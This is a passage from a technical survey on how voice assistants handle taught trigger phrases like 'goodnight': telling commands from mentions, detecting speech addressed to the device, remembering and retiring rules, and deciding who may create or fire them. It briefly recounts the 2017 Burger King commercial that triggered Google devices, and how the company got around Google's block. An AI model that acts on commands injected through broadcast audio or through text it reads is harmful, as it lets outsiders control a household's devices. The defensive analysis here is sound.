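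Whichever method a rule uses, the assistant should store counterexamples with it. These are utterances that resemble the trigger phrase but should not start the rule, such as "I had a good night" for the goodnight rule. When a language model does the matching, the assistant can include the counterexamples in the rule's description. *SKILL++* used exclusions in a similar way, and on their own they reduced the number of required skills displaced by generic or redundant ones from 83 to 55. With literal matching, a counterexample mainly protects against later changes. For example, if a developer allows extra words around the phrase, the stored counterexample will show that the rule now fires on "I had a good night".

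Botender generates test messages that probe unclear or overly narrow wording, so users don't have to think of all the counterexamples themselves. Users mark each response as good or bad. In a five-day trial, six communities saved 800 cases, 95% of which Botender had generated. Botender reruns the saved cases whenever someone tests an edit, which shows whether a fix for one message has broken the response to another. A home assistant should also rerun its saved cases when a user adds a rule or the model changes, since either can affect rules that nobody has edited.

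A text-only counterexample can't distinguish a command from ordinary conversation when both use the same words. If a household stored "goodnight" as a phrase to ignore because people say it to each other, the rule triggered by "goodnight" would never run.

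## Telling a command from a mention

Even when an assistant recognises every word and matches the right rule, it still has to work out who the speaker is addressing and whether they want the rule to run now.

### Using a word and mentioning it

Philosophers distinguish between using an expression and mentioning it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* (2005), "Jim went to Paris" uses the word "Jim" to talk about a person, while "'Jim' has three letters" mentions it to talk about the word itself. Similarly, a guest who says "Goodnight" on the stairs uses the word, and a child who asks how to spell "goodnight" mentions it.

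Writers usually mark a mention with quotation marks. Speech has no obvious equivalent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, because people rarely say "quote" and "unquote". A transcript has quotation marks only if the speech recogniser predicts where they belong.

Philosophers disagree about where to draw the line between using words and mentioning them, and a speaker can do both at once. Suppose the goodnight rule fails to run and the user says, "Alexa, I said goodnight!" Grammatically, this reports an earlier utterance, but the user is also repeating the command, so an assistant that ignored every mention would again fail to run the rule.

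The distinction between use and mention also leaves out the most common source of confusion, which is ordinary use of the trigger phrase. Someone who says "goodnight" to a partner is using the word, not mentioning it. The rule also makes the word a signal, so the assistant has to tell that signal apart from both farewells and mentions.

### Eight ways to say it without giving the command

| Kind of utterance | Example | What the assistant should do |
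|---|---|---|
| Quotation | "And the bear said, 'Goodnight.'" | Nothing |
| Question | "Alexa, did I say goodnight?" | Answer |
| Negation | "Alexa, don't do goodnight tonight." | Skip the rule until tomorrow |
| Report of the past | "I said goodnight at ten and the hall light stayed on." | Nothing, or offer help if the user is talking to it |
| Plan for later | "I'll say goodnight when the film's over." | Nothing yet |
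| Joke | "Goodnight, diet," over a second slice of cake | Nothing |
| Editing the rule | "Alexa, change what goodnight does." | Open the rule for editing |
| Speech to another person | "Goodnight," to a partner | Nothing |

A search for "goodnight" anywhere in the transcript would fire on all eight, while literal matching of the whole utterance would normally fire only on the last. It could also fire on the bedtime story if the parent paused before the bear's line and the device treated that line as a new utterance.

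Running the rule would be wrong for the question, the negation and the edit, and so would ignoring the user. A model that can choose only "run" or "ignore" will therefore get all three wrong. It also needs options such as answering a question, suspending the rule or opening it for changes.

### What a wake word settles

Apart from accidental activations, a wake word usually shows that the speaker is addressing the device, but not what the speaker wants. "Alexa, did I say goodnight?" is addressed to the assistant, but someone who asks it from bed probably wants to know whether the doors are locked. If the assistant ran the goodnight rule in response, it might lock out a person who had gone into the garden.

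People also mention wake words. *Device-directed Utterance Detection*, a 2018 Amazon paper by Mallidi, Maas and colleagues, lists examples of recorded speech that was not meant for the device, including "talk to alexa but we're talking to danny right now".

A harder case arises when the owner explains the rule to a babysitter: "When you go up, just say 'Alexa, goodnight.'" The device correctly detects its wake word, followed by the stored phrase. If it passes on only the audio after the wake word, no later step can distinguish the explanation from a command. A device that also kept the second or two of sound before the wake word could take "just say" into account.

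### Detecting speech addressed to the device

Device-directed speech detection estimates whether an utterance is meant for the machine. Assistant makers want it for cancelling accidental activations and for letting people continue a conversation without repeating the wake word.

Mallidi and colleagues used three kinds of evidence. One neural network processed the sound, and another processed the transcript letter by letter. The speech recogniser supplied 18 measurements, including its confidence and the number of alternative transcripts it considered. Low confidence suggests background conversation, because a recogniser built for commands works less well on other speech. A final network combined all three into one decision. The test used 50,000 recordings of people near Amazon devices.

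| Evidence | Equal error rate |
|---|---|
| Wording only | 20.1% |
| Sound only | 10.9% |
| Recogniser's measurements only | 9.3% |
| All three | 5.2% |

Two of these sources, wording and the recogniser's confidence, probably help less with a trigger phrase. Wording is useful because most commands are short and similar, whereas people ramble in conversation, but "goodnight" has the same wording whether it is a command or a mention. The recogniser should also be about equally confident in both cases. The remaining sources are the sound of the voice and what people said beforehand.

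In *Selective Attention System (SAS)*, Kim, Anjum and colleagues (2026) summarise earlier findings that speech to a device tends to be louder, slower and more deliberate than speech to a person, with a higher and more varied pitch. These are averages, and the pattern could easily reverse at bedtime, when a tired user may mutter "goodnight" to the assistant after saying it slowly and brightly to a toddler.

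Amazon researchers continued to work on detectors that use only sound because the recogniser's measurements take more computation and some may not be available until the utterance ends, according to *Streaming ResLSTM with Causal Mean Aggregation for Device-Directed Utterance Detection* (2020). A sound-only detector can start classifying the utterance while the person is still talking.

At Apple, Wagner, Churchill and colleagues (2024) have since given a language model sound, transcripts and signals from the recogniser together, in *A Multimodal Approach to Device-Directed Speech Detection with Large Language Models*. This reduced the equal error rate by up to 39% compared with text alone and up to 61% compared with sound alone. The larger gain over sound suggests that text was the better single source. Amazon found the reverse, perhaps because its letter-by-letter network could extract less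 from a transcript than a language model can. *SELMA* (2025), also from Apple, uses one model to detect the wake phrase, judge whether speech is meant for the device and transcribe it. It outperformed systems built for each task separately.

### Follow-up speech without a wake word

Error rates rise sharply when the wake word is missing. *Adaptive Knowledge Distillation for Device-Directed Speech Detection* (Chi, Pesce and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector trained at Apple that is small enough to run on the device. The researchers tested it on three ways of addressing an assistant.

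| How the user addresses the assistant | Equal error rate |
|---|---|
| "Hey Agent" | 1.05% |
| "Agent" | 4.19% |
| Follow-up with no wake word | 8.70% |

The rows use different test recordings, so the missing wake word may not explain the whole difference. A bigger model would not remove the difference. The model that Chi and colleagues used to train the small detector has about 16 times as many parameters and still had a 7.74% error rate on follow-ups.

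The previous request can help an assistant decide whether the next remark is meant for it. *Device-Directed Speech Detection for Follow-up Conversations Using Large Language Models* (Rudovic, Dighe and colleagues, 2024) uses recordings of 1,300 people who worked together on tasks such as crosswords and asked an assistant for help. Each example pairs a request to the assistant with what someone said next. About one in five of these follow-ups was meant for the assistant.

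The researchers trained a language model, Vicuna, to classify the follow-up from text. In some versions, the model received the recogniser's eight best guesses instead of one, each with a score for its estimated likelihood. For "turn it up a bit", the guesses might include "term it up a pit".

| What the model received | Equal error rate | False accept rate when 10% of commands are missed |
|---|---|---|
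| Follow-up, one transcript | 10.5% | 11.4% |
| Follow-up, eight transcripts | 9.5% | 8.3% |
| Previous request and follow-up, one transcript each | 8.5% | 6.1% |
| Previous request, and eight transcripts of the follow-up | 7.9% | 4.8% |

These results depend on the training. With written instructions alone, the same model wrongly accepted 46.7% of the speech not meant for it, even in its best configuration. Vicuna is small and old by current standards, so a newer model would probably need less training.

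Even the best version in the table is hard to tune for a household that dislikes repeating itself, because reducing missed commands from 10% to 5% raises the false accept rate from 4.8% to 16.7%. Knowing the previous request may also help less with "goodnight" than it does on average. "Turn it up a bit" obviously continues "play music", but a "goodnight" after the weather forecast could be meant for the assistant or for a partner.

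The system that Kim and colleagues built for Attention Labs uses a longer stretch of conversation and no transcript at all. It filters out sound from other directions, then a small classifier gives the utterance a confidence score, c. A further component looks at the scores and timing of the last eight seconds and produces a multiplier, α, between 0 and 1:

c′ = α × c

The device passes the speech on only if c′ reaches a threshold, normally 0.70. The value of α stays near 1 after a clear request to the device and falls towards 0 while people talk to each other.

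The F1 score on 60 hours of recordings was 0.86 from sound alone and 0.95 with a camera. The camera version's score dropped to 0.57 without the eight-second history. History probably matters less in ordinary speech, because the company deliberately included utterances such as "do it again", whose addressee nobody could identify from the words or the voice.

This history could be misleading for the goodnight rule. A couple might say goodnight to each other, and then one of them might say it to the assistant. The previous eight seconds contain only human conversation, so α is low, and because α can only reduce the score, even a clear command may fall below the threshold. The same history would correctly keep the assistant from acting on the couple's goodnights to each other.

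Television causes the opposite problem, increasing the share of other speech that the system wrongly accepted from 2.1% in normal conditions to 7.8%. Raising the threshold to 0.82 reduced that to 3.4% but lowered the camera version's F1 score from 0.95 to 0.92.

### Language models as judges of who is speaking to whom

An assistant based on a language model can use the conversation to judge who is being addressed. Al-Ratrout, Sharmin and Barmaki (2026), in *Who Is Talking to the Agent?*, tested three freely downloadable models on scripted conversations between two people and an assistant in a virtual room. When the wording made the addressee clear, two of the models were right 99.5% and 98.6% of the time. The third, nemotron3, responded to 61.9% of the turns meant for the other person. It often replied to remarks like "Fair enough, Robin, let's lock down those milestones."

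The researchers also wrote turns that could have been meant for either listener, as with a bare "goodnight". From the text alone, the model qwen3.6 identified the right listener 56.0% of the time, against 50% for guessing. When the prompt added which listener the speaker was facing, the model was right 99.5% of the time if that listener was the addressee. But if the speaker faced the wrong listener, this information lowered its accuracy from 55.0% to 9.2%. Warning the model that head direction can mislead helped only modestly.

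These models received exact head directions from a virtual world. A smart speaker without a camera can't detect where people are facing, and at bedtime people say goodnight while looking at a phone or a light switch. Al-Ratrout and colleagues also cite an earlier test on recordings of real three-person conversations. GPT-4o identified the addressee 80.9% of the time, barely more than the 80.6% it would have scored by always giving the most common answer. Adding gaze estimated from video lowered its accuracy to 75.2%.

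*BEARING* (2026), a study of group conversations, seems to suggest that cameras and microphones hardly matter for this judgement. A transcript alone came within about one percentage point of every richer input. Al-Ratrout and colleagues probably got a different result because they deliberately removed the clues that surrounding words often give about who is meant in an ordinary discussion. "Goodnight" at the end of an evening can follow almost anything, so it is closer to their ambiguous turns.

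Names are useful evidence but can mislead. In *Know Your Role, Take Your Turn* (2026), every model did worst on utterances that named someone other than the addressee. An example of such an utterance is "Alexa didn't lock up last night", said to a partner.

In *Duplex-MPE*, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested such sentences directly. They generated 2,000 conversations among three or four people with an assistant called Aria present, and voiced them with a speech synthesiser. Some turns mention Aria without asking for anything, such as "See, this is exactly why we keep Aria in here." Given a transcript with the speakers labelled, Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed silent on 92.3% of these turns. It answered 94.7% of the requests that named Aria, but only 30.4% when the researchers replaced the name with a clue from the context. A household that used this model without a wake word could expect few interruptions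 but many missed requests.

The same paper tested eight speech systems that listened to the audio continuously and received no transcript. The best, MiniCPM-o 4.5, responded to about 95% of requests whether or not they named Aria, and stayed silent on about 93% of the turns that required silence. PersonaPlex responded to almost every request, but only because it talked nearly all the time, and it stayed silent on just 4% of the turns that required silence. A high response rate alone is therefore weak evidence that a system can recognise a command.

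### Whether language models keep use and mention apart

Knowing who is being addressed does not settle whether the trigger phrase is a command or a mention in the question about Grandma, the bedtime story or the request to change the rule. Evidence on how models handle this distinction comes mainly from other settings. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) asked models whether online posts used harmful language or only mentioned it. Some posts stated hateful or false claims, and others repeated such claims to reject them.

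GPT-4 mistook mention for use in 20.0% of the replies to hate speech and 23.4% of the replies to misinformation. It mistook use for mention about 4% of the time. An assistant with the same error pattern would miss few real commands but would act on many trigger phrases that were only mentioned. GPT-3.5 Turbo tended to err the other way, classifying half of the genuine misinformation as mention, so the direction of the error depends on the model.

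Quotation marks did not help. When labeling misinformation, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 25.0% of replies with quotation marks and 9.8% of those without. The researchers suspect that people who quote word for word tend to repeat harsher language. If so, adding quotation marks to a spoken transcript might help less than expected, although a trigger phrase like "goodnight" is not harsh.

Better instructions did help. Gligorić and colleagues gave GPT-4 a definition of the distinction between use and mention, with examples, and told it to consider that distinction before deciding whether a post was harmful. The share of replies it wrongly labelled as hate speech fell from 8.9% to 1.6%, and the share it wrongly labelled as misinformation fell from 10.2% to 4.2%. It also missed slightly more of the harmful posts. A home assistant's prompt could cover the eight kinds of utterance in the table above in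 the same way, but the assistant might then miss a few more commands.

GPT-4 is several generations old, and current models probably make fewer of these errors. In the more recent experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro still gave a wrong response to about one in 13 turns that mention Aria. Both experiments also used sentences longer than a typical trigger phrase, with more words to show what the speaker meant.

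### One false firing in five

The effect of an error rate of around 5% depends on how often people say the phrase without meaning the command. Suppose a household says "goodnight" 40 times a week and means it as a command seven times, once a night. The assistant listens without a wake word, and its classifier catches 95% of the commands and accepts 5% of the other uses.

- Correct firings: 7 × 0.95 = 6.65 a week
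- False firings: 33 × 0.05 = 1.65 a week
- Share of firings that are false: 1.65 / (6.65 + 1.65) ≈ 20%

Although the classifier is right 95% of the time, one in five activations is wrong. Over a year, the system would turn off the lights and lock the doors about 86 times when nobody had given the command, and would miss about 18 genuine commands.

The share of speech meant for the device accounts for this. In Amazon's 2018 test, about three-quarters of the recordings were meant for the device. If the classifier misjudged 5.2% of those and 5.2% of the rest, fewer than 2% of the utterances it accepted would be wrong. In the example household, the same error rates would make more than 20% of the firings wrong.

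The published systems give similar results when their error rates replace the invented ones:

| Detector and setting | Correct firings a week | False firings a week | Share of firings that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rudovic and colleagues, missing 5% of commands | 6.65 | 5.51 | 45% |
| Rudovic and colleagues, missing 10% of commands | 6.30 | 1.58 | 20% |
| Chi and colleagues, follow-ups at the equal error rate | 6.39 | 2.87 | 31% |
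| Kim and colleagues, sound only | 5.81 | 1.25 | 18% |

The last row uses the system's acceptance rates, 83.0% for device-directed speech and 3.8% for person-directed speech. All four rows assume that "goodnight" is as easy to classify as the average utterance in each test. It is probably harder, because its wording doesn't indicate whether the speaker is addressing the device or a person.

To cut false firings to one in 20 while still catching 95% of the commands, the classifier could wrongly accept only about 1% of the other 33 utterances. None of these detectors comes close to that without a wake word.

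The household can achieve more by choosing a trigger that people rarely say without meaning it as a command. If it chose "operation bedtime" and said it only once a week without meaning it, the original classifier would cause 0.05 false firings a week, or about one every 20 weeks. Keeping "goodnight" but requiring "Alexa" before it would also exclude nearly all of the 33 farewells, stories and jokes.

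## Remembering a rule and noticing that it has lapsed

An assistant can recognise "Alexa, goodnight" as a command and still do the wrong thing, because it has forgotten the rule or hasn't noticed that the rule has lapsed. A lapsed rule is one that the assistant still holds after its purpose has been fulfilled, cancelled or overtaken. Suppose a user says, "While my sister's staying, leave the hall light on when I say goodnight." If the assistant forgets this, the sister has to find the bathroom in the dark, and if it doesn't notice that she has gone home, the hall light stays on every night.

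The risk depends on where the assistant keeps the rule. Alexa saves routines in its app, where they remain until someone deletes them. An assistant that learns a rule in conversation may keep it only in its context (the text a language model reads before each reply) or in a memory store (notes from earlier conversations). Research on how well models remember such instructions mostly uses written conversations and simulated days. None of the studies below tests a spoken trigger phrase.

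### Prospective memory

Prospective memory means remembering to do something later, when a cue appears, without a prompt from anyone else. Retrospective memory means recalling something from the past in answer to a question. If a user asks "What happens when I say goodnight?", the assistant uses retrospective memory and can tell from the question what to look for. When the user just says "goodnight", the assistant has to notice for itself that an earlier instruction applies.

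People find this hard too. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) gives the example of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma, who left a cello in the trunk of a taxi. Ma could presumably have said where the cello was if asked.

The researchers tested both kinds of memory on the same conversations. When a question asked GPT-4o about an earlier fact, it answered correctly at least 98% of the time, even in conversations of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words). When it had to bring up the fact unprompted, its success rate fell from over 90% in the shortest conversations to under 40% in the longest. The model could still find the information in the long conversations, so increasing the amount of text it could read would not have helped.

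### Live and resolved cases

TriggerBench contains 1,265 tasks built from 488 scenarios. Early in each conversation, the user mentions something that will matter later, such as putting a cello in a taxi's trunk. After several turns about other things, the user gives the cue, for example by saying that the taxi has arrived. The assistant should then bring up the cello. Other scenarios involve deadlines, rules users set for themselves, interrupted tasks, and temporary shortcuts in code.

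Every scenario has a live version and a version in which the cue comes with another request, such as a question about Thai restaurants. Of these scenarios, 289 also have a version in which the assistant should not intervene. In some of these, the matter has already been resolved, for example because the driver has reminded the user about the cello. In others, the researchers changed the details so that the user's rule no longer applies, for example by keeping a takeaway order within a spending limit.

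| Model | Live case | Live case with another request | Resolved or no longer applicable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.91% | 22.34% | 82.70% |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.36% | 36.68% | 76.82% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 89.75% | 64.55% | 42.90% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning effort | 98.16% | 91.60% | 43.94% |

The figures show how often each model did the right thing. GPT-5.2 almost never missed a live case, but it also gave an unnecessary reminder in 56.06% of the cases in the last column. If half of all cues concern resolved matters, the share of its interventions that are warranted is:

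98.16 / (98.16 + 56.06) ≈ 64%

On the same assumption, 78% of GPT-4o's interventions would be warranted, but it would miss more than a third of the live cases. The share of warranted interventions also depends on how many cues concern resolved matters. If only one in ten did, 94% of GPT-5.2's interventions would be warranted, so a household could gain a lot by clearing out lapsed rules.

Stricter instructions helped in some cases but hurt in others. On a sample of 260 tasks, Zhang and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to stay silent unless a reminder was absolutely necessary. Its accuracy rose from 41.7% to 55.0% on resolved cases but fell from 92% to 57% on live cases with another request. With this prompt, an assistant that hears "Goodnight, and what's the weather tomorrow?" might give the forecast but fail to lock the doors.

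The benchmark tests reminders, and an unnecessary reminder wastes only a few seconds of the user's time. The same error rate would be much worse in an assistant that locks doors.

GPT-5.2 was the newest model in that test, but two other studies include GPT-5.4. *ProMemAgent* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5.4 a full record of a person's recent activities and asked whether the person needed help at that moment. The model intervened in 24.0% of the cases where it should have stayed silent. These cases differ from TriggerBench's, so the lower rate doesn't show that GPT-5.4 is better at noticing resolved matters.

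*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) simulates a week of 80 steps in which an agent has to carry out 81 tasks at the right moments while doing other activities. The user sometimes reschedules, replaces or cancels a task. The paper tests eight models, including GPT-5.4, in eight configurations, and the best method had an F1 score of 65.1%. Methods that caught more of the tasks often did so by acting too readily.

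### Why taught phrases are easier to remember

Most users in TriggerBench never ask for a reminder. They mention a fact in passing, and the assistant has to work out that it will matter. Someone who teaches a trigger phrase gives an explicit instruction, and models remember explicit instructions much better than passing mentions.

Zhang and colleagues measured the difference by adding a request such as "If I seem to have forgotten about that, please give me a heads-up." In scenarios like the one with the cello, GPT-4.1's success rate in live cases rose from 57.4% to 100%. With 40,000 tokens of conversation, it rose from 31.5% to 80.6%. But the request also made the model more likely to speak up after the matter was resolved, and its accuracy on those cases fell from 82.4% to 73.2% in the shorter conversations.

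A second advantage of taught phrases is that the cue repeats words from the rule. "Goodnight" appears in both the instruction and the utterance that should trigger it, whereas "I've arrived" has no words in common with a remark about a cello. In three of the benchmark's categories, more than 94% of the cues shared no content words with the earlier remark, compared with only 5% in the category about users' own rules. At 100,000 tokens, GPT-4o still succeeded about 90% of the time in the category about users' own rules, while its results in the three categories with little word overlap fell sharply.

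Shared words may not explain the whole gap, because a remark phrased as a rule is also easier to recognise as something to act on. Still, a user who says "Night, everyone" instead of "goodnight" probably loses some of the advantage of shared words.

### How an assistant loses a rule

A model can fail to follow an instruction that is still in its context. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal (2026) gave three models formatting instructions, such as writing in capitals or ending with a particular phrase, with and without other tasks in the same prompt. Adding five arithmetic problems reduced how often o4-mini followed the instruction from 86.1% to 66.7%.

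Compliance fell most for instructions to do something at the end of the response. After a single arithmetic problem was added, DeepSeek-V3.1 ended with the required phrase 50 percentage points less often, but it avoided forbidden words no less often than before. Each type of instruction had only six prompts, so the exact figures are uncertain. The pattern still makes sense, since a model can check for forbidden words all the time, but a closing phrase, like a trigger phrase, matters only at one moment, and the model has to remember it then.

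A hard task earlier in the conversation has a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues had a Qwen model solve a competition mathematics problem between the user's remark and the cue. The model gave the right reminder about 76% of the time after problems that needed around 3,000 tokens of reasoning, and about 40% after those that needed 50,000. An assistant that has just helped with a teenager's homework might therefore be more likely to forget the hall light.

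Repeating an instruction can help a model follow it. When Mittal put the instruction under a prominent heading and ended the prompt with a reminder to follow it, compliance rose to between 90% and 100%. These prompts also left out the original writing task, so part of the gain may have come from the lighter workload. In a separate test of several instructions at once, the reminder raised average compliance by less than six percentage points, and in some cases compliance fell. Without any extra work, o4-mini followed five instructions together only 55% of the time. A household's 20 rules wouldn't all apply to the same utterance, but a general reminder to follow every rule may not make the assistant much more likely to follow any one of them.

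A rule moved from the context to a memory store can also lose the condition under which it applies, because many stores use a language model to summarise each conversation. *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested four such systems on short essays containing facts that hold only under a certain condition. In one essay, a character called Thorne starts building clockwork figures only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10. The stored notes recorded that Thorne builds the figures and keeps a motivation chart, but not the threshold of 8.

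When the rule spanned three separate sentences of the essay, all four systems compressed it too much. A stronger model inside the memory system didn't generally help. A comparison system that stored the full text made no summary errors, but it was worse at combining facts from different conversations. The hall light instruction could also be compressed too much. A note that "the user likes the hall light on at night" would omit the trigger phrase and the sister's visit, and without the visit the assistant couldn't tell when the rule should end.

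Even a complete note is useless if the assistant doesn't retrieve it. Memory stores usually retrieve notes by how closely their meaning matches the latest utterance, and an extra request changes the utterance's meaning. In TriggerBench's category about users' own rules, a basic retrieval system found the relevant remark in 95.5% of live cases, but in only 69.9% when the cue came with another request. The best of the four memory systems in that study also always kept a short list of important facts in the prompt, so it did not have to search for them.

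### Noticing the cue and deciding to act

A cue can remind the assistant of a rule when it isn't yet time to act. "Don't do goodnight yet, Sam is still out" should bring the goodnight rule to mind, but the doors should stay unlocked. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes PRO-MEMORY, which handles recalling a rule and deciding whether to act on it as separate steps.

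PRO-MEMORY stores each intention with its goal, any condition for acting, a label that marks it as single-use or recurring, and links to the observations that support it. When something new happens, the system selects up to eight intentions that the event might affect and rereads the linked observations. A language model then makes one of five judgements about each intention:

- **Act**, because the goal is unmet and the moment is right.
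- **Observe**, because a fact is missing and the system can look it up.
- **Wait**, because the intention still stands but its moment has not come.
- **Satisfied**, because somebody has already achieved the goal.
- **Invalidated**, because the user has withdrawn the request.

In one example, a user asks the agent to share some slides once they have approval. The agent should choose "wait" when it sees a discussion of revisions and "act" when it sees the approval notice. A final check compares the proposed action with whatever else the agent is about to do.

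On PM-Bench, the design raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's F1 score from 52% without memory to 76%, and more than halved its false alarms. In one case, the user scheduled a call to an insurance desk and later cancelled it, and PRO-MEMORY stayed silent at the original time. A-Mem, a memory system that looks for related notes, proposed the call too early and then proposed it again after the cancellation.

Xu and colleagues' ProMemAgent looks for intentions that people never state. It uses video, sound and phone notifications, and might detect that someone has run out of oat milk and mention it when they pass a grocery shop. For each event, it stores descriptions of future situations in which the event could matter, and links the event to later developments, such as the person buying more milk. When a new situation resembles one of those descriptions, the system retrieves the event and its latest development.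 A separate model decides whether the need exists, is still unmet and can be met now.

In an experiment without the links, the system found the same 66.7% of the needs it should have acted on, but its rate of unnecessary interventions rose from 4.3% to 14.7%. The links greatly helped it notice that a matter was over, without improving how well it remembered. A home assistant could link the hall-light rule to a later remark such as "My sister got home safely", so that it reads both when somebody says "goodnight".

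### Memory or a separate table

Instead of relying on model memory, an assistant can keep a table of rules and check it on every utterance. *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped* (Zhao and Wu, 2026) tests a version of this on PM-Bench. Each row holds a trigger, an action and a status (pending, done or cancelled). At every step, a language model adds new intentions and edits any that the user has changed. Ordinary code then removes rows that can't apply, such as those for a different day. The model chooses among the remaining rows, and the code marks completed ones as done.

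| Where the agent kept its intentions | DeepSeek-Chat, F1 | DeepSeek-Chat, changed tasks missed | Gemma-E2B, F1 | Gemma-E2B, changed tasks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 67.7% | 55.6% | 4.2% | 100% |
| Six memory systems | 46.5–58.3% | 66.7–100% | 0–6.6% | 88.9–100% |
| Separate table | 82.9% | 22.2% | 66.2% | 77.8% |

DeepSeek-Chat did worse with each of the six memory systems than with no store. The table helped both models, most of all Gemma-E2B, which is small enough to run on a household device. But Gemma-E2B still missed most of the tasks the user had changed, probably because a model has to recognise the change before the code can record it.

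The evidence on lapsed rules is weaker. The percentages for changed tasks are all multiples of a ninth, which suggests they cover only nine tasks, the six rescheduled and three replaced in the simulated week. The week had only two cancellations, too few to show whether a table stops an agent from acting on a cancelled rule. The table's advantage in this test came from helping the agent remember more, since with DeepSeek-Chat it also led to slightly more false alarms (8.8 per hundred steps, compared with 6.3 for the conversation alone).

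A fixed trigger phrase suits a table even better than these tasks do. Literal matching needs no model, so a long conversation or a difficult homework problem can't cause a missed phrase. A slightly looser match can catch some other wordings. *Memory That Looks Forward* (Groff, 2026) describes a similar ledger whose simple keyword matcher recognised 13 of 16 reworded triggers. The ledger never promoted a resolved entry in 53 tests, but Groff designed the tests and assumed that every entry was correct and up to date.

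A home assistant should keep its rules in a table and use code to track their dates, counts and status. It still needs a language model to notice when someone teaches, changes or withdraws a rule in conversation. The assistant should write each change into the table immediately rather than rely on a model to remember the remark later.

### Ending a rule

A rule such as "Next time I say goodnight, leave the hall light on" should work once. PRO-MEMORY retires a single-use intention when it issues the action, not when it only considers acting. When Bei and colleagues turned this retirement off, false alarms increased. If someone on television says "goodnight" at eight, the false firing could use up the rule before the user goes to bed. The assistant should mark a used rule as done and keep it, so that the user can restore it. If the action can fail, as when a bolt jams, the assistant should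 wait for the device to confirm success before retiring the rule.

When a rule ends on a set date, code can enforce that date reliably once the assistant has interpreted it correctly. "Until Friday" may or may not include Friday night. A bedtime rule set for "tonight" fails if it expires at midnight and the user goes to bed at half past twelve, so it should expire in the morning. The assistant can settle both points by telling the user the last night the rule will run.

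A user can cancel a rule explicitly by saying "Forget the hall light rule." "Don't do goodnight tonight" only suspends a rule. "My sister's gone home" cancels the hall-light rule without mentioning it, but the assistant can recognize this only if it stored the sister's visit as the reason for the rule.

In Zhao and Wu's table, the model edits a rule's row when the rule changes, so later checks are simple, but a mistaken edit alters the rule. PRO-MEMORY instead keeps the original request and links a rescheduling to it as new evidence. This preserves what the user said, but a model must later interpret the two together. A home assistant could combine the approaches by editing the row while keeping the earlier version and the remark that prompted the edit. If the user teaches a rule again with different hours, the new version should replace the old one in the same way.

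The assistant could periodically ask whether rules are still wanted, since some have no end date and nobody thinks to cancel them. Neither PRO-MEMORY nor Zhao and Wu's table includes such a question. Asking about each of 20 rules every three months would mean 80 questions a year, or more than one a week. The assistant would do better to ask only about rules that haven't run for months and rules with a temporary reason, such as a visit, an illness or a season.

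A household may keep triggering a rule it no longer wants, because people go on saying "goodnight" whether or not they want the hall light on. A question that repeats the original reason is easy to answer: "You asked me to leave the hall light on while your sister was staying. Is she still here?" If nobody replies, the assistant can safely end this rule, since the worst result is a dark hall, but it should not end a rule that locks the doors just because nobody answered.

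## Who may create a trigger and who may set it off

Permission to create a rule is separate from permission to set it off. While the sister is staying, she may say "Alexa, goodnight" herself. The household probably wants the lights to go off when she says it, but may not want her to change what the phrase does.

Creating a trigger gives a person more power than setting one off, because the creator chooses the actions. Those actions may run weeks later, when someone else says the phrase and the creator is out of the house. A person who sets off the goodnight rule can only start actions that the household has already chosen.

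For the full goodnight rule, including the locks and the alarm, a household might set the permissions like this:

| Person | Create or change rules | Fire the goodnight rule |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Yes | Yes |
| Partner | Yes | Yes |
| Child | Only for the child's own room | No |
| Guest | No | During the visit, if the household agrees |
| Voice on television | No | No |
| Author of a text the assistant reads | No | No |

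The child can't set off this rule because a seven-year-old who goes to bed at eight could lock out a parent who is still in the garden. A separate phrase, such as "kids' bedtime", can turn off the lights in the child's room. Households will differ on the first four rows, but none has a reason to let a television character or the writer of an email that the assistant reads create a trigger or set one off.

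*KRATOS* (2019) reports that most smart-home platforms at the time gave a user either full control or none, though some smart locks offered guest access that expired. *Automation of Smart Homes with Multiple Rule Sources* (2024) proposes finer permissions, arranged like a family tree with each user below the person who added them. If two rules conflict, the rule from higher up wins. A homeowner could also stop a resident from setting the temperature below 5 degrees. Outsiders such as an electricity company get "recommend-only" permission, which lets them suggest a rule but not impose it. The tree works for a parent and a child, but it can't settle a conflict between partners on the same level, and putting one partner above the other would settle every conflict in that partner's favour.

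### What a voice can establish

In April 2017, Burger King used a television commercial to set off other people's devices. An employee in the commercial said, "Okay Google, what is the Whopper burger?" (Kell, 2017, *Burger King’s New TV Ad Will Trigger Your Google Devices Without Permission*). The question was supposed to make any Google Home speaker near the television describe the burger. Google quickly blocked the commercial, but Burger King found a way around the block (Fortune, 2017). Marc Rotenberg of the Electronic Privacy Information Center said the group had already warned regulators that "it is not simply the owner that activates the device" (Roberts, 2017, *Burger King’s Scheme to Turn On Google Home*).

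The commercial only asked a question, but a commercial that said "Okay Google, goodnight" could turn off the lights in every home that had chosen "goodnight" as the trigger for that. An advertiser is much less likely to use a phrase like "operation bedtime".

One possible remedy is speaker recognition. The assistant compares the voice in new speech with a few recordings of each household member, much as a phrase detector compares the words. A match is evidence of whose voice it is, but it doesn't show that the person is in the room, since the voice could come from a recording. It also doesn't show that the person meant the command or gave it freely.

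Even when a match is used only as evidence of identity, its reliability depends on the conditions. *OpenSVBench* (Shangguan, Xu and Wang, 2026) tested 18 publicly available systems on 9.15 million pairs of recordings, covering 11 kinds of conditions. *InterBias-SV* (2026) compared 12 systems on emotional speech. The equal error rates below measure how well systems tell voices apart, not how well they tell phrases apart.

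| Speech | Systems | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test of English media speech | One recent system | 0.14% |
| All 11 kinds of conditions | Best of 18 | 9.96% |
| Three-second clips from the same kind of media speech | Mean of 18 | 4.7% |
| Half-second clips from the same kind of media speech | Mean of 18 | 31.2% |
| Varying accents and dialects | Mean of 18 | 24.76% |
| Neutral speech | Mean of 12 | 8.3% |
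| Angry speech | Mean of 12 | 19.9% |

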